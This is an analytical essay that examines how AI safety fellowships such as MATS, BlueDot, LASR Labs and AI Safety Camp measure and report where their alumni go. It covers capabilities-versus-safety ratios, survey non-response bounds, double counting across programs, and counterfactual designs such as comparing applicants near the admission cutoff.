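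The 1.4 percent is the weakest of these figures because it describes one person. Clay's 4.5 percent conflicts less with 8 to 1 than it seems to. About a third of his profiles (218 of 647) came from MATS. If 10 percent of those people were in capabilities, they would make up 22 of the 30 people he counted, and the other eight fellowships would have supplied the remaining eight. Several of those fellowships train people for policy or journalism, so few of their alumni would become machine learning engineers. The two figures also cover slightly different jobs. Clay left out capabilities work at smaller companies, but he may have included policy staff and people whose profiles don't name a team.

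### Is a company safety job a success?

Bergal treats safety jobs at companies much like other safety jobs. She lists Anthropic's safety teams alongside nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, and her examples of people doing high-impact work include an alignment researcher at OpenAI and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Nanda says that a job at Anthropic, with a good mentor, settled him in AI safety. Bergal thinks many of the people hired by both the companies and the nonprofits would have more impact founding or joining groups that bring others into the field.

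One argument for working at a company is access to the best models, but Kidd said in the interview that this access matters more for some research than for others. Outsiders can do excellent interpretability work on openly available models that are somewhat behind the frontier. Research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one benefits more from the newest systems, because the worrying cases may appear only in them. So the argument is weaker for interpretability researchers, who could do much of the same work at a nonprofit.

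Kidd also argued that when one company has a safer model that performs nearly as well as its rivals', governments can more easily demand the same safety from every company. He still called the current race between companies reckless.

A commenter on Bergal's post, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to some efforts to recruit people into the field. In short, he asked whether a program funnels people into places where the incentives favor building more powerful AI. By this test, a person's employer matters more than the name of their team. A safety researcher at an AI company may influence its decisions, but may also find it hard to oppose a launch that colleagues and shareholders want.

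Others object to the research itself. One commenter argued that methods for making current models behave well could speed up AI development but fail on systems far more capable than people. If so, some alumni MATS counts as working on alignment belong on the other side of the ratio. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Kidd was unsure whether this had been harmful on balance, and thought someone else would soon have done it anyway. He even said that "all safety work is capabilities work". If he is right, the 8-to-1 ratio describes the purpose of people's jobs but not their effect on how fast AI advances.

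The broadest objection in the thread was that concern about AI risk helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so spreading that concern may have done more harm than good. Bergal, who posts as abergal, replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it for the people now trying to reduce the risks. Without it, she thought, the world would face the same dangers "more blindly" and with little extra time. She expected most programs to add far more to safety than to capabilities, because AI already attracts so much money and talent from elsewhere. That reasoning is convincing for a program the size of MATS, but Bergal's team funds many of these programs, and she didn't give an estimate.

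### Can a mixed flow still help?

Kidd's case for MATS allows for some alumni not working in safety. In 2023, responding for MATS to critics who thought "mass movement building" was drawing too many people into AI, he argued that most scholars would have worked in machine learning anyway, since the median scholar was already a graduate student in a technical subject. MATS also discouraged people mainly interested in an AI career by paying less than industry internships and asking applicants detailed questions about safety.

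He then estimated that adding one typical MATS scholar to safety was worth adding five to ten median capabilities researchers. He wrote that safety had more easy problems left and that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation". He thought MATS was very unlikely to produce even one to five capabilities researchers per cohort, but that the program would still be worthwhile if it did.

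On the later ratio, it probably did. The 27 to 45 people across the eight programs completed by the end of 2025 average about three to six per program. The 2026 comment also raises the value of a safety researcher to about 100 median capabilities researchers, though it says ten "isn't crazy". At a ratio of 8 to 1, the eight safety alumni would offset 40 to 80 median capabilities researchers under the 2023 estimate and 800 under the newer one.

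The argument's weak point is its reliance on the median researcher. Alumni on Anthropic's pretraining team help build some of the most advanced models, so they probably do much more to advance AI than a typical researcher in the field. Under the 2023 estimate, they would have to do 40 to 80 times as much as a typical researcher, on average, to cancel out the eight people in safety. That is a lot, though a few exceptional people could do it. The estimates are also guesses, and the central one rose at least tenfold in three years without a published calculation.

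Another commenter used invented numbers to defend programs whose alumni go into both capabilities and safety. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This shows how much a small field gains from new people, and Kidd has put the real AI safety field at only 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. But improving the ratio is too easy a test. A program that sent 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety would also lower it slightly, to 9.9:1, and few funders would want to support that. The test also ignores the speed of AI progress, so someone who thinks the main problem is how little time is left will care about the 500 extra capabilities researchers, whatever happens to the ratio.

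Kidd has since become more impatient with caution about growth. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he notes that an influential 2022 memo warned against diluting the quality of the field, while frontier AI companies went on to grow two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution. This is a fair argument against keeping safety organizations small, but it doesn't address the concern that some of the people they train will help those companies grow.

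### Programs that recruit for their host

Anthropic is unusual in giving a figure for a single company, itself. It reports hiring 35 percent for safety work, which would be about 70 people if all of its 200 or so fellows had finished.

The 35 percent isn't directly comparable with MATS's 75 percent. Anthropic chooses the fellows, supervises them for four months and then decides whom to hire, while most MATS alumni have to convince an employer that didn't run the program. The Anthropic fellowship is partly a long job trial, so a high rate may mean that it is a good way to recruit. The rate also depends on how many positions Anthropic has open, so more hiring would raise it even if the fellows were no better than the previous group.

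People who consider a company safety job a success would read the 35 percent as a minimum, since other fellows do safety work elsewhere, while people who object to such jobs would read it as the share of fellows who went to the wrong place. Both would want to know how many fellows Anthropic hired for other work, particularly now that the program has widened beyond safety, but Anthropic doesn't report the share who went into capabilities work. MATS said in 2023 that it used low pay to deter people who mainly wanted an AI career. Anthropic can't do the same, because it pays its US fellows more than twice as much as MATS pays its fellows.

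Independent programs can recruit for a host too. Many MATS mentors work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and mentors help choose their own fellows, so an alumnus hired by a mentor's company has followed much the same path as an Anthropic fellow. Nonprofits also hire this way. Adam Kaufman did MATS at Redwood Research and has worked there since. He told Bergal that he couldn't have gotten the job without the chance to intern there. MATS could use its own records to report how many alumni work for their mentor's employer.

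### Counting them

Programs can publish their figures without settling the dispute about company jobs. In the invented cohort of 20 people, 16 do safety work, including three on company safety teams, and one does capabilities work. That is a ratio of 16 to 1, but someone who thinks the company safety jobs mainly help the companies would calculate 13 to 4, or about 3 to 1. Readers can calculate both ratios only if the program lists those three jobs separately.

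For each frontier company, a program could report how many alumni work in safety, capabilities, policy and other jobs, and how many it can't classify. MATS has enough alumni to do this without identifying many individuals, and smaller programs could combine the figures for several companies. Programs should ask alumni what their team does, because job titles often don't show it. They could also publish anonymous descriptions of borderline jobs, as MATS did in 2024. The three descriptions MATS published are more informative than either the 7 percent or the 1.4 percent figure.

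## How complete are the published figures?

Readers can recount company safety jobs for themselves only if a program publishes the numbers behind its percentage, and most programs don't. In 2026 an outsider checked how much they do publish. The author of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, whom commenters address as Laura Thomas-Walters, is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. She went through the published results of 17 of them, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, Talos, Horizon, Astra, ERA and the Anthropic fellowship, and looked for five things:

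| What the program had published | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| The response rate of the survey behind its outcome figures | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |
| A cost per outcome that includes overheads | 1 |
| Outcome measures that it had fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| Any comparison with similar people who didn't attend | 0 |

MATS is one of the two programs in the first row because it reported a response rate, 46 percent, for its 2024 survey. Without a response rate, readers can't tell whether a percentage describes most of a program's alumni or a small group of enthusiasts.

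For the invented cohort of 20 people, a program that chose its measure after seeing the results could report anything from 40 to 100 percent. ARENA comes closest to avoiding this problem, since it has judged five cohorts by the same four criteria. But it has changed which job outcomes it reports, giving the number of people in hiring processes for only the last three of the five cohorts.

Thomas-Walters used AI tools to find the figures, then checked each one against the live page. This should catch figures the tools got wrong but not figures they missed, and most of her findings are that something is missing. Still, staff from MATS and ML4Good replied to her, and neither pointed to a comparison group she had overlooked. Her counts also leave out GovAI, Pivotal, IAPS and ML4Good. Adding ML4Good, which published its assessment after reading hers, would raise the first three rows to 3, 3 and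 2 out of 18.

Programs and funders also know more than they publish. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without releasing the results, and that he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. Another commenter wanted the funder to publish its analyses of grants above $10 million, since its staff had presumably already done the work.

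### Strong numbers in recruitment posts

Thomas-Walters noticed that the highest figures appear in the documents with the least supporting detail. Her examples are LASR Labs's 90 percent, from recruitment posts, and Talos's 70 percent, from a donation appeal. MATS and ARENA, which publish impact reports, give lower figures and discuss their limitations.

LASR Labs used the same 90 percent figure to recruit for summer 2026, with a March deadline, and for winter 2027, with a September deadline. The later post names some employers, including the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, an OpenAI team that tests for dangerous capabilities, and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. So LASR Labs apparently counts grantmaking as AI safety work, which MATS's 2024 survey categories didn't clearly cover. The post also says many alumni are doing safety research in PhD programs or still working with their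 supervisors, but it's unclear whether the 90 percent includes them.

Talos Network's *Support Talos AI policy placements* gives the fraction behind its percentage, which most reports don't. It also lists key uncertainties, including whether European institutions care where funding comes from, whether government placements do more good than think tank ones, and whether experienced fellows have more impact than junior ones, but none of these concerns how Talos counted the 58.

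MATS is a partial exception too, because the 78 percent in its survey report is almost the same as the 80 percent it later used for recruiting. The report differed mainly in showing the response rate, the separate categories and a corrected mistake. ARENA's numbers are low largely because it counts jobs on the last day of the course.

BlueDot Impact, one of the largest organizations, gives the least detail. It states on its home page that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course", but doesn't define an impactful role. It also reports more than 10,000 alumni there, and 25 percent of them would be more than 2,500 people. On the same page, BlueDot puts the number of people working to make AI go well at only a few thousand, and Kidd has estimated that 2,000 to 4,000 people work full-time in AI safety. BlueDot's graduates could hardly make up most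 of the field, so either "impactful roles" includes many jobs outside AI safety, or "graduates" means a much smaller group than all alumni, such as the people who answered a survey.

Thomas-Walters suggested that rigor "appears to run inversely to funding". AI Safety Camp has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year without a grant from a major funder, and it is the only one of the 17 programs to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot, by contrast, has raised $35 million. Kidd offered an explanation in reply: AI Safety Camp probably commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was going badly, while better-funded programs had little reason to. But he also pointed out that MATS has the most money of these programs and tries to share a lot of data, which is a fair counterexample. With only 17 programs and no agreed measure of rigor, the pattern may only reflect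 a few memorable cases.

Kidd also thought that an independent analysis wouldn't necessarily be better than Coefficient Giving's own. Another commenter objected that choosing the best available grants, which is a grantmaker's job, isn't the same as measuring what each one achieved. Kidd then agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, but said it would need people with a deep understanding of AI safety, who are hard to hire. That expertise seems necessary for judging how much a piece of research reduces risk. Counting where alumni work takes much less, and one person has already done it for nine programs without a formal definition.

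### Clay's count of nine fellowships

Christopher Clay collected the data for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* in a summer 2025 project and published the post on January 2, 2026. Thomas-Walters dates the post to January 2024, which can't be right, because a comment under it compares Clay's data with the 446 alumni MATS had by the end of 2025.

Clay looked for people who mentioned one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn and found 647, some of whom were still taking part. He then recorded what other fellowships they had done:

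| Fellowship | Profiles | Did one before | Did one after | Did any other fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 | 15 | 45 (21%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 | 12 | 24 (20%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 | 17 | 25 (30%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 | 10 | 17 (25%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 | 12 | 20 (32%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 | 9 | 11 (21%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 | 3 | 8 (26%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 | 0 | 1 (5%) |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 (33%) |
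| Total | 647 | 80 | 72 | 139 (21%) |

PIBBSS is a research fellowship aimed at people with PhDs, and Tarbell places people in journalism. The rows add up to 665, or 18 more than the total, probably because some people appear under two fellowships and Clay counted them once in the total. But some people who did both GovAI and IAPS must appear only under GovAI, because Clay counted nine links between the two, while only four of the 12 people in the IAPS row had done any other fellowship.

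Clay's best-known result is that around 80 percent of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He reached it quickly and called it "directional". He found it encouraging that the average fellowship matched the 80 percent that MATS was advertising at the time.

The programs' own figures make the match look a little too close. If the MATS, GovAI and Talos profiles had the rates those programs report (80, 60 and 70 percent), about 289 of those 398 people would be in safety work. For the whole dataset to reach 80 percent, 229 of the other 249 people, or 92 percent, would also have to be in safety work. ERA, Pivotal, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS are unlikely to do that much better than the three programs that publish figures. When a reader was surprised by the result, Clay agreed that it would be odd if every fellowship kept as many people as MATS.

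Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, since GovAI leaves out temporary jobs and Clay presumably didn't. Current participants also raise the rate, because they are all doing safety work. Removing them would lower it from 80 percent to about 78 if they made up a tenth of the profiles, and to 75 if they made up a fifth.

The bigger problem is that many alumni don't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay estimated that his profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni, though this varies by program. He found 62 people from Talos, which counted 83 alumni in its appeal, but only 218 from MATS. A commenter who compared the 218 with MATS's figure of 446 suggested two reasons for the missing people. Some may have left AI safety for fields where MATS means little to employers, and others may be senior enough in AI safety to have removed it to avoid unwanted messages. The commenter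 thought the first reason was more common, and it probably is.

Clay's 80 percent covers only the alumni he found. If he found half of all alumni, the true rate is between 40 percent, if nobody he missed works in AI safety, and 90 percent, if everyone he missed does. If he found a third, the range is 27 to 93 percent. MATS has a full list of its alumni, so its 80 percent could be better evidence than Clay's, even though Clay explained more of his method.

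### How much non-response can change a survey

The same calculation for the 2024 survey by MATS gives a range that is nearly as wide. Of about 157 alumni, 72 answered, 56 of them doing alignment work, and 85 didn't answer. If *q* is the share of those 85 who were also doing alignment work, the rate for all alumni is (56 + 85*q*) / 157:

| Share of non-respondents in safety work | People in safety work | Rate for all 157 alumni |
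|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 36% |
| 20% | 73 | 46% |
| 40% | 90 | 57% |
| 60% | 107 | 68% |
| 78%, the same as respondents | 122 | 78% |
| All | 141 | 90% |

Non-respondents are more than half of the group, so every 10-point difference in their rate changes the overall rate by more than 5 points. Anyone who quotes the 78 percent as a fact about MATS alumni is assuming that non-respondents were doing just as well as respondents.

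Neither end of the range is realistic. The rate could be 36 percent only if all 85 had left alignment within about two years, and MATS's later figure rules this out if it is even roughly correct. In autumn 2025, MATS reported that 80 percent of the alumni who had graduated before 2025 were in safety work. That group had at most 348 people, so at most about 70 were doing something else. Even if all 70 came from the first four cohorts, the other 87 of those cohorts' 157 alumni, or 55 percent, would still have been in the field. Some may have joined it after the survey, and MATS may have left out people it couldn't find, so 55 percent isn't a strict minimum for 2024, but it is much more plausible than 36 percent.

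The share of alumni in safety work would be 90 percent only if everyone who didn't answer was in safety work, but 22 percent of those who did answer were not. The 2024 survey probably had the same bias toward successful alumni that MATS acknowledged in its 2025 survey.

The bias could be weaker than it looks, though. In the 2024 survey, 46 percent of respondents wanted more connections to collaborators, and 39 percent wanted job recommendations. Alumni who still want a program's help have a reason to answer its emails, while those with busy jobs at safety organizations may not get around to it. The two effects partly cancel out, and the true rate for 2024 was probably between the high 50s and the high 70s.

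A profile search would narrow this range. At ten minutes a person, looking up the 85 non-respondents would take about 14 hours. Suppose staff could classify 70 of them, about the success rate of the quantum summer school that traced its alumni, and found 42 in safety work. Adding the 56 respondents in safety work makes 98 people, with 15 still unknown, so the rate for all 157 would lie between 62 and 72 percent. That is a range of 10 points instead of 54, and it requires no assumption about why people hadn't answered.

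Even a small random sample would help. If staff looked up 20 of the 85 and found 12 in safety work, the rate for all alumni would most likely be between 58 and 78 percent. The search would take little more than three hours. Staff could also look up the 72 people who answered the survey and compare their profiles with their answers, to measure how often a search misclassifies someone and correct for it.

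Searching for alumni who don't answer surveys matters more as a program grows. MATS got 123 responses to its 2025 survey. If it invited all 446 people who had finished by the end of that year, the response rate was about 28 percent. If 80 percent of respondents worked in AI safety, which is in the upper part of the range MATS gave in its analysis, the rate for all alumni could be anywhere from 22 to 94 percent. The survey alone would then be almost useless for estimating that rate. LASR Labs may have found out about all its alumni, which should be feasible for cohorts of 12 to 16. But if its 90 percent figure came from a survey that 46 percent of alumni answered, the true figure could be anywhere from 41 to 95 percent.

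### When programs count

A count at a fixed time after the program treats every cohort equally but misses later results. Kidd wrote in reply to Thomas-Walters that MATS's most important results, such as new research organizations, leading positions on safety teams and research that defines a field, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. BlueDot's count stops at six months. GovAI's one-year count would include more, but an alumnus who spent that year in a temporary post and got a permanent one in month 14 would still be counted in the 40 percent.

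Students are the most common example of alumni whose career outcomes take a long time to appear. Almost half of MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort was partway through a degree, and someone with three years of a PhD left may not look for a job until long after any of these counts. If the PhD isn't about safety, they would look like a failure until then, even if they planned to move into the field as soon as they graduated.

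Waiting longer also has drawbacks. A commenter with experience in global health suggested following people for three to five years, which is normal in that field. Kidd considered even 6 to 18 months a long time to wait, because he expects AI with human-level general ability within a few years. A five-year follow-up would also describe the program as it was before MATS doubled the size of its cohorts, started a founder track and changed how it selects fellows.

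A count of what alumni are doing now needs no waiting, but it combines people who finished last year with people who finished long ago. This can change the rate even when nothing about the careers has changed. Suppose that in every cohort 80 percent of alumni are in safety work one year after a program, 70 percent after two years and 60 percent after three. The program has doubled in size each year:

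| Cohort finished | People | In safety work now |
|---|---|---|
| Three years ago | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Two years ago | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| One year ago | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All | 140 | 104 (74%) |

If the program had instead taken 40 people every year, the rate would be 70 percent, so growth accounts for four points of the 74. The following year, if it takes 80 people again and 50 percent of the oldest cohort remain, the rate will drop to 70 percent. The program could easily mistake this drop for a problem with its latest fellows, who did as well as everyone before them.

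Growth lowers the share of alumni in the field if new alumni are less likely to be in it because they are still looking for work. This may be why MATS's figure fell from 80 to 75 percent. Whether growth raises or lowers the share, recent cohorts have the most weight in it.

The rate also depends on the wording. If nobody joins the field late, LASR Labs could say that 80 percent of these 140 people "have gone on to work in AI safety", MATS could say that 74 percent are "now working" in it, and the share who stay for three years would be 60 percent. Programs could avoid most of this confusion by giving the rate for each cohort one, two and three years after it finished. Clay lists this as a question that his dataset could answer. But people who leave the field probably stop mentioning the fellowship over time, so the retention rates for his older cohorts would be too high.

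### Counting the same person twice

In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 people had done another fellowship, including 13 who had done one before and one after. Together, the 647 had attended programs at least 799 times. The true number is probably higher, because fellows are less likely to mention junior programs on LinkedIn.

He found the strongest links between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 each. MATS and AI Safety Camp had nine, as did GovAI and IAPS, while MATS and ARENA had seven. ERA seems to feed other programs, since 20 percent of its alumni went on to another fellowship, almost twice the average.

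Clay thought it wasn't "enormously efficient" for more than a tenth of fellows to do another fellowship afterward. A commenter who had MATS's records, probably Kidd, compared this to undergraduates doing several internships. The comparison seems reasonable, especially for someone moving from ARENA, which teaches skills, to MATS, where they do research. But if that person then joins Apollo Research, both programs can correctly count them as an alumnus working in AI safety, although Apollo has filled only one job.

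Three invented programs show what happens when someone adds up the figures. Each has 10 alumni, of whom 8 work in AI safety. Four people attended two of the programs and one attended all three, and all five of them work in AI safety:

| | Alumni | In safety work | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Program B | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Program C | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Added together | 30 | 24 | 80% |
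| Different people | 24 | 18 | 75% |

Five of the 24 people attended more than one program, about the same share as in Clay's data. Each program's 80 percent is correct, but together they placed 18 people, not the 24 you get by adding up their placements. The overall rate is also lower, at 75 percent, because the five who attended several programs were all in safety work and were counted in each program's rate. In reality, some people who do a second fellowship later leave the field, so the effect would be smaller.

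Counting the same alumni at more than one program matters most for cost figures. If three programs each spent $200,000 and each counted eight alumni in safety work, each could report a cost of $25,000 per alumnus. But if those counts included only 18 different people, a funder that paid for all three programs spent $600,000, or about $33,000 per person. Coefficient Giving is in a similar position because it funds MATS, ERA, GovAI and Talos, among others.

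A single program can also count the same person twice. The same commenter said that on average about 10 percent of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. If MATS got its total of 446 by adding up cohorts, it trained about 400 different people. If all of the returning fellows are in safety work and MATS counted them twice there too, the share of alumni in safety work would fall from 75 percent to about 72 percent.

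A program can't fully correct for overlap with other programs because it doesn't have their participant lists. It can ask its alumni which other programs they have attended, then publish how many of those it counts as placed also attended another program. Kairos is building a shared database called Talent Commons, with information about program participants and job applicants who agree to be included. If enough programs joined, they could count each person once. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how grantees track outcomes, and it could make reporting the overlap a condition of its grants.

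## Does a placement show that the fellowship made a difference?

Even a total that counted everyone once wouldn't show how many people the fellowships brought into AI safety. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not otherwise have gone into safety work and the job would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good. If an equally good candidate would have taken the job, the program has changed who holds it, but the field is no larger.

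A placement rate can't test either condition, because it covers what alumni are doing but not what would have happened without the program (the counterfactual). For example, a very selective program and a program for beginners might each have 100 alumni. The selective program has 75 alumni in AI safety, 60 of whom would have entered the field anyway. The beginners' program has 40, only five of whom would have done so anyway. The selective program has the higher placement rate, 75 percent against 40, but it brought in 15 people while the beginners' program brought in 35. If employers could have filled half of those 15 jobs just as well with other candidates, the selective program added only seven or eight people.

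### What alumni think would have happened

Fellowships usually estimate what would have happened without them by asking alumni. In its 2024 survey, MATS reported that 78 percent of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Only 68 percent of respondents, about 49 people, had published anything on alignment, so the 78 percent presumably means about 38 of those 49. The figure also combines people who thought this was likely with people who only thought it was possible. Another 10 percent said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

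On jobs, rather than publications, MATS asked alumni who had got past a first interview how the program had helped. Eight percent said it hadn't, 49 percent said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38 percent said it had given them credentials that employers could recognize. MATS didn't report how many thought they would have found a safety job without the program.

These answers are guesses about what would have happened without the fellowship, and some are hard to make sense of. One respondent, who had organized two conferences, wrote that probably neither would have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months. Founders tend to give clearer answers. Marius Hobbhahn wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS", while Jesse Hoogland thought Timaeus's research agenda would probably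 have come about anyway, but more than a year later.

MATS also found that 30 percent of respondents, about 22 people, would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant finding in the report. People keen enough to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be choosing people who were already on their way and counting their careers as its results. But the same answer could mean that these alumni valued the mentors and colleagues so highly because they couldn't get them anywhere else. Ryan Kidd similarly argues that the best fellows would presumably take a better option, such as a job at a safety organization, if they had one.

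The 30 percent figure fits both explanations because it measures motivation, and not all motivated people find jobs. One respondent, for example, had been applying for safety positions for years. To distinguish between the explanations, MATS would need to know what happened to equally motivated applicants it rejected.

Some alumni thought MATS had made things worse for them, which a placement rate can't show. A former machine learning engineer thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another alumnus called the experience slightly negative overall, because it made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement. MATS didn't say how many gave answers like these, though it said many simply answered "no".

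### Before and after

BlueDot Impact got closer to an answer by comparing what people were doing before and after its 2022 course on AI alignment. Staff judged from the CVs and career plans in the applications that 18 of the 342 people offered a place (5 percent) were already working on AI safety. In 2024 they looked everyone up online, sent out a survey, and counted 123 people (36 percent) working on AI safety roughly full-time. An ordinary placement rate would include all 123, but the number of people working on AI safety had risen by 105.

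BlueDot then compared those 105 people's careers with their original plans. Eighty-five had already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied, and BlueDot thinks the course got them there sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot first says that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, but its conclusion credits the course with all 20. Either way, the course changed the career direction of at most about one in six of the people a placement rate would have included. At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or £1,200 for each person in safety work and £7,500 for each of the 20.

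Career plans are a reasonable guide to what people would have done without the course, and BlueDot recorded them beforehand instead of asking people to remember them later. But they can be wrong in both directions. Some of the 85 might never have found a job without help, and some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety anyway, since ChatGPT came out later that year and public interest in AI grew enormously. BlueDot also didn't reliably know who had attended in 2022, so some of the 342 may hardly have taken the course. Looking up the 108 applicants who got no offer would have taken about 18 hours at ten minutes a person, and would have shown how many similar people entered the field without the course.

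In 2024 Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, a small research consultancy, used a stricter test in their assessment of AI Safety Camp. Only 24 people, about 10 percent of all participants, answered their survey, so they also traced 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of those 101, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something afterward, not counting their camp project or work that grew out of it. Holton and Yagudin then removed everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 8 percent of those traced, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

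In the survey, four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't answer, the share would be four of 249, or 1.6 percent. Holton and Yagudin estimated 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence in that range. Their estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher is the middle of a wider range, $6,000 to $60,000, that depended on the camp's budget and the share they assumed.

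The method is careful about people who were already researchers, but it still depends on judgment. One publication is enough to count as becoming a researcher, while someone who went into engineering or policy without publishing doesn't count. Holton and Yagudin also warn that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed it. Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and the organizers paid Arb $10,000 and commented on a draft. Holton and Yagudin's example of a typical researcher the camp produced is Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb. They disclosed the connection, and Holton, who led the investigation, said he had expected to find almost nobody whose direction the camp had changed.

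BlueDot's 20 people are 6 percent of those offered a place, so both estimates fall between 5 and 10 percent. The similarity may be a coincidence, and it would be a mistake to apply that range to MATS, because people usually reach MATS later in their careers. One person who commented on the Arb assessment started at AI Safety Camp, attended two MATS programs and then lived on research grants. AI Safety Camp and MATS could each reasonably claim to have made the difference, and perhaps neither would have been enough alone.

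### Comparing applicants around the cutoff

Neither BlueDot nor Arb tracked rejected applicants. None of the 17 programs in Thomas-Walters's audit has published a comparison with rejected applicants either, although she says all of them score applicants and have their contact details.

She proposes a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose that a program admits everyone who scores 70 or more. An applicant with 71 is probably about as able and committed as one with 69, but only the first does the fellowship. The program would look up what everyone within a few points of the cutoff was doing 18 months after the decision, and compare the admitted applicants with the rejected ones. If 75 percent of the admitted group and 50 percent of the rejected group were working full-time in AI safety, the fellowship would have raised that share by about 25 percentage points. The full method also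 estimates how outcomes rise with the score on each side of the cutoff, and measures the jump at the cutoff.

This works only if small differences in score are mostly noise, and there is good reason to think they are. When a senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale and rated them again later, individual ratings typically changed by about a point. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". MATS found that the information in applications explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, depending on the cohort. These figures understate how well applications separate strong from weak applicants, because mentors rated only the people MATS accepted, but they do suggest that the order near the cutoff is close to arbitrary.

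The main practical problem is that most cohorts are small. Suppose a program compares 20 people on each side of the cutoff and finds 15 of those above it and 12 of those below it in safety work. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 44. With 200 people on each side and the same percentages, the range would be a gain of about 6 to 24 points. LASR Labs, with 12 to 16 people per cohort, could never reach that size alone. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling data from several programs, although the result would be an average across programs that may work quite differently.

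MATS is large enough to try comparing applicants just above and below a cutoff, but it doesn't have a single cutoff. For its summer 2026 program, staff used a composite score to choose about 600 of the 2,200 applicants for the final stage. Mentors' research streams then ranked the applicants who had chosen them, and MATS put 63 people who didn't get an offer on a waiting list. MATS found that streams almost never ranked the lowest-scoring applicants in the final stage, so hardly anyone on either side of the composite score cutoff became a fellow, and comparing them would be nearly useless. The waiting list is more promising because whether someone on it gets a place depends partly on who else turns one down, which is close to luck. Economists have used waiting lists like this to estimate how attending an Ivy League or similar college affects later earnings.

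Rejected applicants also go to other fellowships. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a fellow writes that Astra and OpenAI's safety fellowship both rejected them before MATS accepted them. If Astra compared its fellows with rejected applicants, this person would count as someone who stayed in the field without a fellowship, even though they had done a different one. Astra's effect would then look smaller. That estimate would be right for a funder asking whether Astra adds anything to existing programs, but not for one asking whether the field needs fellowships at all.

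Comparing people near the cutoff is also weak evidence about the strongest fellows. An applicant rater for ML4Good objected that programs exist mainly for the few participants with the most impact, who are never near the cutoff. Replying to a similar objection from another commenter, Thomas-Walters argued that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have reached the field without help, so the program may make more difference to those who barely got in. She is probably right about whether people end up in safety work. But a fellowship could still change what a brilliant researcher goes on to do, and a yes-or-no measure of employment would miss this. The comparison is most useful for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60.

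A commenter with experience in global health pointed out that a program could run this comparison privately and publish it only if the result was good. Another comment recommended that programs publish their definitions and planned analysis first, and have the jobs classified by someone who doesn't know who attended. Both precautions take very little time or money.

### Kidd's replies

Ryan Kidd answered that MATS mainly tries to speed up talented people's move into safety careers and doesn't aim for every placement to be a job the person couldn't have got otherwise. He had said much the same in a 2024 comment on the Arb assessment. He thought that without MATS, a typical fellow would apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

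A placement rate is a poor measure of whether a fellowship made a difference. Suppose MATS gets someone into a safety job after six months who would otherwise have taken two years. MATS will seem to have added a person to the field if it counts after one year, but to have made no difference if it counts after three. The real gain is 18 months of work, which is a lot if, as Kidd expects, AI with human-level general ability is only a few years away. Thomas-Walters pointed out that speed should be easier to test than conversion, because a program could compare how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants took to get their first safety job.

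The global health commenter also suggested a stronger test, which was to choose one round of fellows at random from the best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors, not MATS staff, choose the fellows. Mentors are unpaid volunteers and harder to find than good fellows, so MATS can't make them work with people they didn't pick. He added that wasting even one cohort could be a significant loss when time is short, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Other commenters disagreed about whether a lottery would be fair. One worried that the best applicant could lose a place by chance, while another thought it would be fine if the program explained the rules beforehand and admitted that its rankings were mostly noise.

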